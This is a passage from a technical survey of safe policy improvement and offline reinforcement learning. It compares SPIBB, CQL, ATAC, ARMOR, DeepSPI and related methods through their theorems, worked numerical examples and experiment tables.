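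| Method | Mean | Value that 99% of runs exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −25.9 | −27.1 |
| Plain planning | −16.4 | −27.2 |
| Plain planning, factored | 5.6 | −4.7 |
| SPIBB | −24.4 | −26.5 |
| SPIBB, factored | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Π≤b variant | −16.6 | −19.7 |
| Π≤b variant, factored | −1.1 | −4.3 |

At this log size, the factored structure mattered more than the safety mechanism. Plain planning with a factored model had the best mean performance and nearly the best performance in bad runs. With only a few episodes, though, it did worse than the baseline, while the SPIBB methods did not.

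Factoring also helps with deterministic baselines, which ordinary SPIBB can never improve. If the baseline always restarts machine 3 in some state, the log has no samples of restarting machine 1 there, but it may have many from other states. On the ring with a deterministic baseline, only the factored methods found improvements.

*Structure Learning for Safe Policy Improvement* (Simão and Spaan, 2019) presents a method that learns from the data which variables affect which, so the user does not have to know this beforehand. In problems with strong structure, it needs nearly as few samples as a method that is given the structure.

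*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools samples for a different reason: one unknown number may determine the probabilities of many transitions. In its version of the grid, every move has the same probability of slipping, so a move in one cell is evidence about moves in the others. In its simulated game of rock-paper-scissors, nine numbers describe the opponent's habits across 1,321 states. With N∧ = 200 and 1,024 repetitions, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100 on both tasks.

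The paper also removes actions that can't be optimal before looking at any data. For each state, it computes the return the policy is guaranteed even if every transition goes to the worst possible next state. It then drops any action that would return less than this even if every transition went to the best one. This requires knowing the rewards and which transitions are possible, but not the transition probabilities. Removing these actions reduced the data needed by a factor of about 100 on Taxi and Pac-Man, and had no effect on the other three tasks. A more exact test with a logic solver was impractical. One solver took six hours to check a single pair, and another hadn't finished after twelve.

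Pooling made the bad runs worse on some tasks. On Taxi, Resource Gathering and rock-paper-scissors, the average of the worst runs fell below the baseline, further than with ordinary SPIBB. The paper's explanation is that one wrong estimate now affects many pairs at once. It adds that all the losses were within the permitted ζ, but that is a low bar. For rock-paper-scissors, ζ was 41.4 at N∧ = 200, and no two policies can differ by more than 40 in a 20-round game with rewards between −1 and 1. At N∧ = 1,000 it was 19.1, and on Taxi it was 2,895. (The paper also prints the formula for N∧ without the square on ζ. At ζ = 0.1, that makes the requirement look ten times smaller than it is.)

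Combining pooled samples with frozen actions causes a more serious problem. SPIBB's proof requires N∧ samples of everything that happens between one free choice and the next, but pooling only supplies samples of the first step. Suppose an action leads from state s to state u. The baseline has taken it only once in s, but the action works the same way in many other states, so pooling frees it. In u, the baseline's own action wins 30% of the time, but the log contains only one attempt, which won. The model therefore estimates that u always leads to a win, and the planner may choose the action leading there over an alternative that wins half the time. Ordinary SPIBB would have kept the action in s frozen. Both papers reuse SPIBB's proof, which doesn't cover this case. The guarantee is sound if pooling leaves no state-action pairs frozen.

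### Loose bounds or a hard problem?

A small example shows roughly how much data a safe decision takes. A machine earns 0.05 per step while it runs, so with γ = 0.95 its total discounted earnings are 1 if it never fails. At each step it may break down permanently. The current operating mode is known to earn 0.5. A new mode earns either 0.6, if its chance of failure is 3.5% per step, or just under 0.4, if the chance is 7.9%. With ζ = δ = 0.1, a safe method must reject the bad version at least 90% of the time. To be useful, it should also accept the good version at least 90% of the time.

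In this example, the best possible test needs about 180 samples of the new mode by the usual normal approximation, and no method can need fewer. SPIBB's formula, with two states and two actions, requires 7.4 million.

Most of the difference comes from how the theorem converts model errors into losses. It multiplies the L1 error by 4V_max/(1 − γ) = 80, as if every error sent the process from the best state to the worst, at every step, and in opposite directions for the two policies. In the machine example, the true multiplier is about 2.5. Using it would alone cut the requirement by a factor of about 1,000, to 7,200. The theorem also ignores the variance, which is small because breakdowns are rare, and this explains some of the remaining gap. It exaggerates the effect of the horizon too. Raising γ to 0.99 increases the sample size for the best test roughly fivefold, to about 960, while the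 requirement from SPIBB's formula grows by a factor of 25.

So the bounds are very loose, at least for problems like this one. But 180 samples is still well above the thresholds of 5 to 20 in the experiments, and it is only enough for a single decision between two known possibilities. If the baseline uses the new mode in 1% of steps, collecting 180 samples takes about 18,000 steps. A planner that makes many such decisions at once needs more samples for each, because any of the decisions could go wrong. In a problem with billions of states, most state-action pairs will never appear in any log, and pooling samples across states can help with those pairs where a tighter bound can't.

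## Deep offline methods and what their theorems promise

A neural network pools samples across similar states without anyone specifying which states are similar. Deep offline methods use these networks in problems with too many states to count, such as controlling a robot from its joint angles. But the network also produces values for actions that nobody has tried, and these values are often much too high.

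### Why networks overrate unseen actions

Most of these methods learn a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Training goes through the log and moves each Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where r and s′ are the logged reward and next state, and a′ is the action that the new policy would take in s′. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace the overestimation to a′. The state s′ comes from the log, but the log may contain nothing like a′ in that state, so Q(s′, a′) is a guess. Some guesses are too high, and the policy picks them because it looks for the highest value. The inflated target then raises Q(s, a), which enters the targets of earlier states. If each step adds an error of 0.1, the total error grows to 0.1/(1 − γ), or 10 with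 γ = 0.99.

An agent that was still collecting data would try the overrated action, earn less than expected and correct the estimate, but an agent learning from a fixed log cannot do this. The greedy planner had the same weakness, though it could count the samples behind its estimates, while a network's estimate comes without a count.

### Staying close to the logged actions

The earliest remedies restrict the policy, as SPIBB does. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) in 2019. It trains a network G to imitate the logged actions. In each state, G proposes several actions, a second network ξ adjusts each one slightly, and the policy takes the adjusted action with the highest value:

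maximise over i: Q(s, aᵢ + ξ(s, aᵢ)), with a₁, …, aₙ drawn from G(s)

The safety theorem for BCQ covers a version that stores values in a table and uses only logged actions. In a finite process with deterministic transitions, that version does at least as well as the policy that produced the log, starting from any logged state. The neural network version has no such theorem. *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Cheng, Xie and colleagues, notes that the neural network extensions of SPIBB and similar methods are also heuristic and lose the guarantee.

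TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu published in 2021, adds one term to TD3, a standard online algorithm for continuous actions such as motor torques. The policy maximises the average over the log of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − ( π(s) − a )²

where a is the logged action and λ puts the values on a common scale. The squared term pulls the policy towards the logged actions however many samples there are. TD3+BC has no safety theorem.

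Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, never evaluates an unlogged action during training. It works in three parts:

1. Fit a state value V(s) to the values of the logged actions by minimising the average of w × (Q(s, a) − V(s))². The weight w is τ when Q is above V and 1 − τ when it is below.
2. Train Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′), which doesn't require choosing a next action.
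3. Train the policy to imitate the logged actions, giving each a weight of exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))).

With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average, and V approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1. In the three-setting service, with estimated success rates as the Q-values, the average is 0.741 and τ = 0.9 gives V = 0.788. The 30 episodes of B have little influence because B makes up only 1% of the log. Kostrikov and colleagues prove the limit for exact values, but such a limit doesn't bound the loss from a finite log.

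### Lowering the values of unseen actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method of Kumar and colleagues, changes the values instead of restricting the policy. It trains the Q-function to minimise

α × ( average Q of the new policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions ) + ½ × average of ( Q(s, a) − target )²

The first term lowers the value of actions that the new policy favours and raises the value of actions in the log. The second is the ordinary training loss. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for a large enough α, the learned value of the policy is a lower bound on its true value. This bound applies to the average over the policy's actions, so the learned values of individual actions may still be too high.

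They also prove a safe policy improvement theorem. In a finite MDP, minimising this objective amounts to finding the policy that maximises

ρ(π, M̂) − α/(1 − γ) × E[ D(s) ], where D(s) = Σ π(a | s) × ( π(a | s) / π_b(a | s) − 1 )

M̂ is the estimated model, and the expectation is over the states π visits in that model. D is 0 when π is the baseline and grows as π moves away from it. In the service, α = 0.05 gives probabilities of 0.354 for A, 0.620 for C and 0.026 for B. At α = 0.0005 or less, the policy always picks B, like the greedy planner. D depends on the baseline's proportions rather than on counts, so a log ten times as long with the same success rates gives the same policy unless the user lowers α.

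With probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting policy is at most ζ worse than the baseline, where

ζ = 2 × ( C_r / (1 − γ) + γ R_max C_T / (1 − γ)² ) × E[ √( |A| (D(s) + 1) / N(s) ) ] − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

N(s) is the number of visits to s in the log. The theorem assumes that, for every pair (s, a), the error in the average reward is at most C_r/√N(s, a) and the L1 error in the transition probabilities at most C_T/√N(s, a). For finite models, Hoeffding's inequality and the L1 bound give values for C_r and C_T. Kumar and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that every action occurs in every logged state, which excludes the unseen actions that the method is meant to handle. "Baseline" here means the action frequencies in the log, which may differ slightly from the true baseline.

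With Hoeffding's constant, ζ in the service is 0.084 at α = 0.05. Guaranteeing no loss at the same observed rates would take about 53,000 episodes, or about 18,000 with the most favourable α. Comparing the policies in a shared model took about 2,000. Most of the difference is because CQL's theorem bounds the two policies' errors separately, so the uncertainty about C that affects both doesn't cancel. In the 25-cell grid with γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, limiting the loss to a tenth of the largest possible return takes about 29 million visits to each state, even with known rewards and before counting any estimated gain.

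The algorithm used in practice differs from the one in the theorem. It replaces the first average with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth version of the maximum over actions, and represents Q with a network. Kumar and colleagues adjust α automatically during training on continuous-control tasks and fix it by hand on Atari games, in neither case deriving it from the theorem. With continuous states, N(s) is 1 for almost every logged state and 0 everywhere else, so ζ has no useful value. Kumar and colleagues extend the lower bound on values to networks, but only for a single small gradient step in which the network behaves almost linearly.

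### Penalising a learned model

Two methods from 2020 train several networks to predict the next state and reward, then plan with the predictions. MOPO, from Yu, Thomas and colleagues, plans with the reward

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

where u is the largest standard deviation that any of the networks predicts. This is the reward-adjusted MDP of 2016 with the networks' uncertainty in place of a radius computed from counts. It gives the same kind of lower bound on the true return if the penalty at every pair is at least as large as the loss that the model's error can cause.

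MOReL, from Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, uses a cut-off instead. If two of the networks' predictions for a pair differ by more than a threshold, the simulated episode stops there with a large negative reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) if max over i, j of ‖fᵢ(s, a) − fⱼ(s, a)‖ ≤ threshold, otherwise −κ and stop

Its theorem assumes a test that reliably separates well-modelled pairs from the rest.

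In both cases, the proof requires a correct measure of the model's error, but the experiments use a substitute. Networks trained on the same log can agree with one another and all be wrong, most easily where the log has no data.

These six methods date from 2019 to 2021, and researchers now often compare newer methods with them or use them as components. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) present a method that wraps around any existing offline algorithm. "Safe" in their title means keeping the average cost below a limit, not improving on a baseline. Their theorem assumes that the offline algorithm comes close to the optimum, but the practical version runs it for only a few gradient steps per round.

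No single method clearly leads in 2025–2026. One strong candidate is CPQL (Kim and Oh, 2026, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*). It combines conservative values with targets that use several consecutive logged steps, which keeps its estimates closer to the values of the data-collecting policy and reduces excessive pessimism. Kim and Oh prove that CPQL performs at least as well as that policy, and it consistently beats one-step methods on D4RL, the standard collection of offline datasets. Those results don't show how it ranks against newer approaches built on sequence models or diffusion models.

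### What pessimism guarantees

Pessimism theory asks how good a policy can be when the log covers only part of the process. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, by Jin, Yang and Wang, answers this for pessimistic value iteration, which plans backwards from the last step. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the update as

Q̂(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + P̂V̂(s, a) − Γ(s, a)

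P̂V̂ is the estimated value of the next state. The penalty Γ has to satisfy one condition, which *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) spells out: with probability at least 1 − δ, the unpenalised estimate is within Γ(s, a) of its correct value at every pair and every step. The guarantee then follows in four steps:

1. After subtracting Γ, every estimate is too low by somewhere between 0 and 2Γ.
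2. The chosen policy is therefore at least as good as its estimate. A lucky error can't make it look better than it is.
3. For any other policy π, the estimate is too low by at most the sum of 2Γ along the path that π takes.
4. The planner chose the policy with the highest estimate, so

ρ(π) − ρ(π_new) ≤ 2 × E_π[ Σ Γ(s, a) ]

The right-hand side depends only on how well the log covers π, as with the robust planner. In the service, with Hoeffding's half-widths as Γ, the method picks C. The bound on C's loss is 0.085 relative to the baseline and 0.565 relative to always picking B, which the log barely covers.

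The baseline usually produced the log, so the penalties along its path are small, and the inequality limits how much worse than the baseline the new policy can be. But the limit isn't zero, so the new policy, like a robust plan, can still be worse than the baseline.

Jin and colleagues' theorem holds however the data collector chose actions, even if they improved the policy along the way, as long as each reward and next state comes from the same MDP. SPIBB's proof is valid only if the baseline produced the log. Jin and colleagues also construct a valid Γ for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, and prove that no method can do much better on these MDPs in the worst case. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes tighter penalties for finite models, based on the variance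 of the next state's value instead of its range.

For neural networks, nobody knows how to compute a Γ that satisfies the condition. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) avoids separate penalties for each pair. For each policy, the method considers every function in a chosen class that approximately satisfies the policy's Bellman equation on the log. It scores the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives the starting state, and searches for the policy with the highest score. This is less cautious than lowering every pair's value separately, because each function has to be consistent across the whole log.

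The guarantee again compares the new policy with any policy that the data covers. A simple measure of coverage is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the policy visits a pair to how often the pair appears in the log. In the service, this ratio is 1 for the baseline, 2.6 for always picking C and 100 for always picking B. Error bounds typically grow with the square root of the ratio, so the bound for always picking B is ten times the bound for the baseline.

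Two assumptions about the function class replace the counts. Realisability means that, for each policy, the class contains a function close to that policy's true Q-function. Completeness means that the exact one-step target of any function in the class is also close to a function in the class. Adding functions makes realisability easier to satisfy but can break completeness, because the class must then approximate the new functions' targets too. Cheng and colleagues assume realisability over all the states and actions that any candidate policy might visit. The log covers only some of these, so nobody can check the assumption from the data.

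### Maximising the worst-case gain

The methods in the previous subsection maximise a lower bound on performance, which Cheng and colleagues call absolute pessimism. Their own method, adversarially trained actor critic (ATAC), uses relative pessimism: it maximises a lower bound on the gain over the policy that collected the data. It trains two networks against each other. The critic f estimates action values, and the actor is the policy π:

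- The critic minimises L(π, f) + β × E(π, f).
- The actor maximises L(π, f) for the critic's answer.

L is the average of f(s, π) − f(s, a) over the logged data, or how much higher f values the policy's actions than the logged ones. E is the average squared Bellman error, which measures how far f is from satisfying π's Bellman equation. The critic is therefore trained to fit the logged data while valuing the new policy as low as possible relative to the baseline.

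With unlimited data and exact optimisation, ATAC's policy is never worse than the baseline for any β ≥ 0:

1. The true Q-function of π has no Bellman error, and its L is exactly (1 − γ) times the true gain over the baseline.
2. The critic minimises the sum of both terms, so its L is no higher than this. L is therefore a lower bound on the gain, up to the factor 1 − γ.
3. If π is the baseline, L is 0 whatever f is. The best policy therefore has an L of at least 0, and so does its true gain.

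This is the argument for robust baseline regret, the 2016 method that maximised the smallest gain over the baseline across all models in the uncertainty set. ATAC replaces the set of models with a set of value functions. In *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) present ARMOR, which uses the 2016 formula with a different set of models. They derive it from ATAC and don't cite the 2016 paper.

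| Method | What varies in the worst case | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust baseline regret | The transition probabilities | An L1 radius for each pair, computed from counts |
| ATAC | The value function, usually a network | A penalty of β times its Bellman error on the log |
| ARMOR | The model, usually a network | A total misfit to the log at most α above the best model's |

Besides working with networks, ARMOR's set also limits the total misfit over the whole log, so the worst model can't make every estimate as bad as possible at once. In the ten-stage example, the rectangular set couldn't guarantee any gain from switching to the alternative method. A set that limits the total misfit, with 95% confidence by the usual normal approximation, would guarantee that the success rate rises by about six percentage points. But such a set isn't rectangular, so a planner can't find the worst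 case one state at a time.

In a one-step problem, ATAC and CQL are the same method. Solving the critic's problem for the service gives the estimated gain minus D/(2β), which is CQL's objective with α = 1/(2β). ATAC with β = 10 therefore assigns 0.026 to B, as CQL does with α = 0.05, and with β = 1,000 it always picks B. The finite-data version of ATAC's theorem has an error term that grows with β/N, so β must grow more slowly than the number of samples N.

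### From the theorems to the experiments

For finite data, Cheng and colleagues prove that ATAC's possible loss against the baseline shrinks as 1/√N for moderate β. Against other policies that the data covers, it shrinks as 1/N^(1/3) with a well-chosen β, so halving the error takes eight times the data. Xie and colleagues had proved a rate of 1/√N for a version that is hard to compute and 1/N^(1/5) for a more practical one, where halving the error takes 32 times the data. All of these bounds contain unspecified constants and a measure of the size of the function class, so they give the rate at which the error shrinks but not its size for a particular log.

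The practical algorithm also differs from the theoretical one, which finds the exact worst critic in every round and returns a random mixture of all the policies it has produced. The practical version takes gradient steps, with a step size a thousand times larger for the critic than for the actor, and returns a single policy. It needs a modified training loss to keep the values from diverging. Cheng and colleagues chose β for each dataset by running the policies in the simulator.

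On a simulated hopping robot, ATAC beat the data-collecting policy for almost all values of β, including a range from 0.01 to 10 on one dataset. Even with a tuned β, it failed on data from people operating a robot hand and from policies cloned from those people. On a pen-turning task, the human data scored 207.8 and ATAC 53.1. None of the other offline methods matched the data-collecting policy on these datasets either. Cheng and colleagues suspect that people's actions depended on more than the current state, in which case no policy in ATAC's class can reproduce the data-collecting policy. The third step of the proof requires that at least one can.

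ARMOR can use any baseline, even one unrelated to the log. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, an agent starts in the middle of a row of five cells, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. The log contains only moves to the left, and the baseline always goes right. A method that relies on the log alone goes left, but ARMOR goes right because some model that fits the log has a large reward there, and any other policy would do worse than the baseline in that model. The 2016 method can also use any baseline in finite models, since its proof only requires the set of models to contain the true one.

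ARMOR's theorem holds if the model class contains the true model, the policy class contains the baseline, and α is at least c × log(|𝓜|/δ), where |𝓜| is the number of models in the class and c is an unspecified constant. The guarantee still holds with a larger α, but improvement becomes less likely. The loss relative to another policy depends on how well the log covers that policy and the baseline, much as the 2016 bound added their average errors.

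The choice of baseline also affects whether ARMOR can guarantee an improvement. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that it can't if the baseline is optimal in some model of the set. If the service's baseline always picked B, ARMOR would keep it, because B might succeed every time. Running ARMOR again with its own output as the baseline doesn't guarantee a further improvement either.

In practice, ARMOR replaces the limit α with penalty weights and searches for the worst model by gradient descent. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if this search stops far from the worst model. They tested ARMOR on 14 datasets with a baseline cloned from expert data. This baseline often took actions that the log didn't contain. ARMOR's policy was better than the baseline on 5 datasets and no worse on the rest, but they counted it as "no worse" if the confidence intervals overlapped, which is more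 likely with few runs. The policy was also the baseline plus a learned correction, so it probably started close to the baseline's performance.

### Safe updates with a learned world model

DeepSPI, by Delgrange and colleagues, extends safe-improvement theorems to agents that keep collecting data. An encoder compresses each observation, such as a screen image, into a short code, and a learned world model predicts the next code and the reward. After each batch of new data, the agent updates the policy, the encoder and the world model together.

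Delgrange and colleagues identify two ways a policy update can go wrong. The world model may be wrong about states the current policy rarely visits, so an update that makes the policy visit them more often can fail. The encoder may also give two states the same code because they are equally good under the current policy, even though the new policy needs to treat them differently.

The remedy for both is to change the policy slowly. For every state and action, the ratio between the new and old probabilities has to stay between 2 − C and C. The safety theorem requires the following conditions:

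- The discount factor γ is above 1/2, and C is below 1/γ.
- Episodes always end eventually.
- States with similar codes have similar rewards and similar next states under the new policy. K_R and K_P measure how fast these can change with the code, and K_P must be below 1/γ.
- The encoder stays fixed during the policy update.

The true gain from an update is then at least the gain in the world model minus

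ζ = T × ( ℓ_R / γ + K ℓ_P ) × ( 1/(1/c − γ) + 1/(1 − γ) )

T is the average episode length, ℓ_R and ℓ_P are the model's average errors in rewards and next codes under the old policy, c is the largest probability ratio in the update, and K = K_R/(1 − γK_P). The theorem uses these average errors instead of counts, so it doesn't require data on every state-action pair.

These conditions are strict. With γ = 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1% of its current value in one update. Suppose the largest increase is 0.5%, episodes last 1,000 steps, the average reward error is only 0.001 and the next-code predictions are perfect. Then ζ is about 300. With rewards between −1 and 1, the expected returns of any two policies differ by at most 200, so the theorem guarantees nothing in this case.

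DeepSPI, the practical algorithm, builds on PPO, a standard online method that removes the incentive to move a probability ratio outside a fixed range. DeepSPI subtracts the model's errors from PPO's estimate of how good each action is, so the same mechanism also limits changes to the encoder. Delgrange and colleagues used the default settings of a public PPO implementation. That implementation's usual Atari settings are γ = 0.99 and a range of 10% either way, about ten times wider than the theorem allows.

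In a small maze built to show the encoder problem, PPO gave two different cells the same code and reached a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI separated them and reached about 8. On 57 Atari games with added randomness, DeepSPI scored higher overall than PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method that trains a world model without limiting its effect on the policy. DeepSPI also predicted next states more accurately than DeepMDP. These scores measure how well the agents learned, not how often an update made an agent worse. A further variant, DreamSPI, comes closest to the situation in the safety theorem because it updates the policy on episodes simulated in the world model. It learned sensible behaviour in several games, but its median score was below those of both baselines.

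### Which bounds a user can compute

The last column of the table concerns a user with one log and no simulator, except for DeepSPI, which collects new data.

| Method | What the theorem guarantees | Main assumptions | Can a user compute the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | At least as good as the data-collecting policy | Finite states, deterministic transitions, a table of values | There is no error term, and the theorem doesn't cover networks |
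| TD3+BC | No safety theorem | – | No |
| IQL | In the limit, the value of the best logged action | Exact values | No |
| CQL | At most ζ worse than the data-collecting policy | Finite states, every action present in every logged state | Yes in small models, no with networks |
| MOPO | A lower bound on the policy's return | A penalty at least as large as the effect of the model's error | No, because the true error is unknown |
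| MOReL | Close to the best policy that stays where the model is accurate | A reliable test for where the model is accurate | No |
| Pessimistic value iteration | Limited loss against any policy the log covers | A valid penalty Γ | In finite models, a lower bound on the new policy's return; the loss against another policy depends on its unknown true path |
| Bellman-consistent pessimism | Limited loss against any policy the log covers | Realisability and completeness | No |
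| ATAC | Almost no loss against the data-collecting policy, for a wide range of β | Realisability, a policy class that contains the baseline, near-exact optimisation | No, because of unspecified constants |
| ARMOR | No loss against any chosen baseline | Classes that contain the true model and the baseline, a large enough α, exact optimisation | There is no error term, but the required α contains an unspecified constant |
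| DeepSPI | At most ζ less gain than the world model predicts | Small updates, a smooth world model, episodes that end | Roughly, from estimated model errors, but ζ is usually too large to be useful |

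## Guaranteed and deep methods on the same tasks

Hardly any of the bounds in the table above can be computed for neural networks, so the choice between methods depends on experiments. Few experiments include both guaranteed and deep methods, and most of those come from the researchers who developed SPIBB.

### SPIBB with a neural network

DQN (deep Q-network) is a standard online method for problems with a small number of actions. It trains Q(s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. SPIBB-DQN, the neural version by Laroche and colleagues, uses a different target:

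r + γ × [ Σ over frozen a′ of π_b(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) + F × max over free a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

F is the baseline's total probability for the free actions in s′. Suppose the next state has three actions with estimated values of 1, 2 and 5, and the baseline takes them with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the third action is frozen, the bracket is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.3, whereas DQN would use 5. If the rare third action's value is inflated, it therefore enters the target with a weight of 0.1 instead of 1.

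With continuous states, the log almost never contains the same state twice, so SPIBB-DQN replaces counts with pseudo-counts. For a given state and action, each logged sample of that action adds 1 − d to the pseudo-count, where d is the distance between the sample's state and the given state. Samples more than 1 away add nothing. Twenty samples at a distance of 0.5 count as ten. Nadjahi and colleagues use a stricter version that multiplies the distance by five, so only samples within 0.2 count.

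The L1 bound used in the tabular proof doesn't apply to pseudo-counts. It assumes repeated draws from one distribution, but pseudo-counts combine samples from neighbouring states, which come from different distributions. How different they are depends on how smoothly the process behaves, which the pseudo-count doesn't measure. Laroche and colleagues prove that the new target leads to the same policy as ordinary SPIBB, but only for finite MDPs. With a network, SPIBB-DQN still copies the baseline's probabilities for frozen actions, but the bound on ζ no longer holds.

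### The helicopter task

Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB-DQN on a simulated helicopter that starts near one corner of a square and should leave it near the opposite corner. The state has two positions and two velocities, and the nine actions apply forward, backward or no thrust along each axis. Random noise disturbs every movement. The reward is up to 10 for leaving close to the target and −1 for leaving far from it or flying too fast. For the baseline, they stopped a DQN policy's online training early and added some randomness to its choices.

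With logs of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 transitions, plain DQN was clearly worse than the baseline on average. Its 10%-CVaR, the mean over the worst 10% of runs, was −1, the lowest possible score. SPIBB-DQN beat the baseline on average for N∧ ≥ 1 and in 10%-CVaR for N∧ ≥ 8.

Each result comes from 300 runs, with 15 training runs on each of 20 logs. Repeated training matters because a network's result depends on its random starting weights and the order in which it sees the data. In a preliminary test on a single log, DQN produced very different policies across training runs, while SPIBB-DQN was stable for N∧ ≥ 4. But the 300 runs provide only 20 independent trials for measuring failures caused by an unlucky log. The worst 30 runs could all come from two logs, and even if none of the 20 logs led to a bad policy, a true failure rate of up to about 14% would still be plausible.

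Laroche and colleagues also varied the noise in the environment while keeping the same baseline and logs of 10,000 transitions. The baseline did better with less noise, which left less room for improvement. A lot of noise made precise flying difficult, but SPIBB-DQN still safely improved on the baseline.

### Soft budgets on the same task

Nadjahi and colleagues ran their budget method, Soft-SPIBB, on the helicopter too, again with 20 logs and 15 training runs on each. They compared it with SPIBB-DQN, plain DQN and a neural version of RaMDP, where κ is the constant that scales the penalty. Each cell shows the mean followed by the 10%-CVaR, at the best setting they found for each method:

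| Method | 1,000 transitions | 3,000 transitions | 6,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-SPIBB | 2.72 / 1.88 | 3.23 / 2.38 | 3.39 / 2.54 | 3.61 / 2.69 |
| SPIBB | 2.74 / 1.91 | 3.19 / 2.37 | 3.30 / 2.41 | 3.39 / 2.46 |
| RaMDP | – | 0.85 / −0.70 | – | 3.21 / 1.65 |
| DQN | −0.91 / −1.00 | −0.72 / −1.00 | 0.07 / −1.00 | 0.22 / −1.00 |
| Baseline | 2.30 / 1.59 | 2.30 / 1.59 | 2.30 / 1.59 | 2.30 / 1.59 |

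The baseline is a single fixed policy, so its true 10%-CVaR equals its mean. The measured value is 1.59 because each test lasted only 1,000 steps and some scored low by chance. The same noise lowers the CVaR of every other method, so the true worst cases of the SPIBB methods are probably better than those in the table.

RaMDP's results depend heavily on tuning. Laroche and colleagues tried values of κ from 0.001 to 0.1 and found RaMDP far below the baseline everywhere. With better tuning, its average performance is comfortably above the baseline at 10,000 transitions. The follow-up study described next used κ = 1 for logs of this size, ten times the largest value Laroche and colleagues tried.

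### When the baseline has to be estimated

SPIBB-DQN receives the baseline's exact action probabilities, but DQN and RaMDP don't, so part of SPIBB-DQN's advantage may come from this extra information. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2020) removes this information and estimates the baseline from the logged data instead. One estimate is a neural network trained to predict the logged actions. The other uses pseudo-counts to compute each action's probability as its share of the nearby samples.

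They generated 1,000 helicopter logs of each size and recorded how often the new policy beat the baseline's mean of 2.27. The table gives the share of policies that did not:

| Method | Baseline probabilities | Failures, 3,000 transitions | Failures, 10,000 transitions | Mean, 10,000 | Score that 99% of runs exceeded, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIBB | Exact | 7.2% | 0.8% | 3.34 | 2.39 |
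| SPIBB | Network | 41.8% | 2.7% | 2.97 | 2.15 |
| SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 48.6% | 7.0% | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB | Exact | 1.0% | 0.0% | 3.54 | 2.82 |
| Soft-SPIBB | Network | 24.0% | 0.4% | 3.30 | 2.47 |
| Soft-SPIBB | Pseudo-counts | 21.5% | 2.0% | 3.45 | 2.09 |
| RaMDP | Not used | 99.4% | 12.4% | 3.16 | 0.23 |
| Double-DQN | Not used | 99.9% | 92.4% | 0.25 | −1.00 |

(Double-DQN is a version of DQN that reduces overestimation.)

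At 10,000 transitions, RaMDP has a higher mean than SPIBB with a network estimate, but it fails more than four times as often, so SPIBB is the better choice for a user who wants at most a 5% chance of a worse policy. At 3,000 transitions, only Soft-SPIBB with the exact baseline keeps that chance under 5%.

How much performance suffers when the baseline is unknown also depends on the amount of data. Simão and colleagues describe the performance loss as small, whereas *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* reports that SPIBB gets significantly worse when it has to estimate the baseline. Both descriptions fit the table, where using the network estimate raises SPIBB's failure rate by 2 percentage points at 10,000 transitions and by 35 at 3,000.

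For finite MDPs, Simão and colleagues prove that using an estimated baseline adds at most

2R_max / (1 − γ) × √( (3|S||A| + 4 ln(1/δ′)) / (2N) )

to the permitted loss, where N is the number of episodes and the failure probability rises by 2δ′. In the 25-cell grid with R_max = 1, γ = 0.95 and δ′ = 0.025, keeping this extra loss below 0.1 takes about 25 million episodes. The proof also treats the estimated baseline as the policy that produced the log, because it makes the log more likely than the true baseline does. That seems reasonable as a heuristic, but it doesn't establish a guarantee over repeated logs.

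### Uncertainty from an ensemble of networks

Distance works as a measure of similarity for a helicopter with four state variables, but not for images. Brandfonbrener, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several networks to predict random noise for every logged state and treat a state as unfamiliar if the networks' outputs there vary widely. The uncertainty of an action is then

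û(s, a) = û(s) / √β̂(a | s)

where β̂ is an estimate of the baseline. With exact counts, this reproduces the usual 1/√N. For example, a state with 400 visits has an uncertainty of 1/20, and an action taken in 4% of them has (1/20)/0.2 = 1/4, which matches its 16 samples.

Their method, deep-SPIBB, uses these uncertainty estimates in Soft-SPIBB's budget. They compared it with behaviour cloning (imitation of the logged actions), BCQ, CQL and a method they call pessimism, which subtracts the same estimates from the values. They tested the methods on logs from two simple environments, Cartpole and Catch, with five kinds of log for each, and on 1% samples of Atari logs.

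| Environment | Logs per result | Against pessimism | Against BCQ and CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 10 | Better | Much better |
| Catch | 10 | Better, by a wide margin | About equal |
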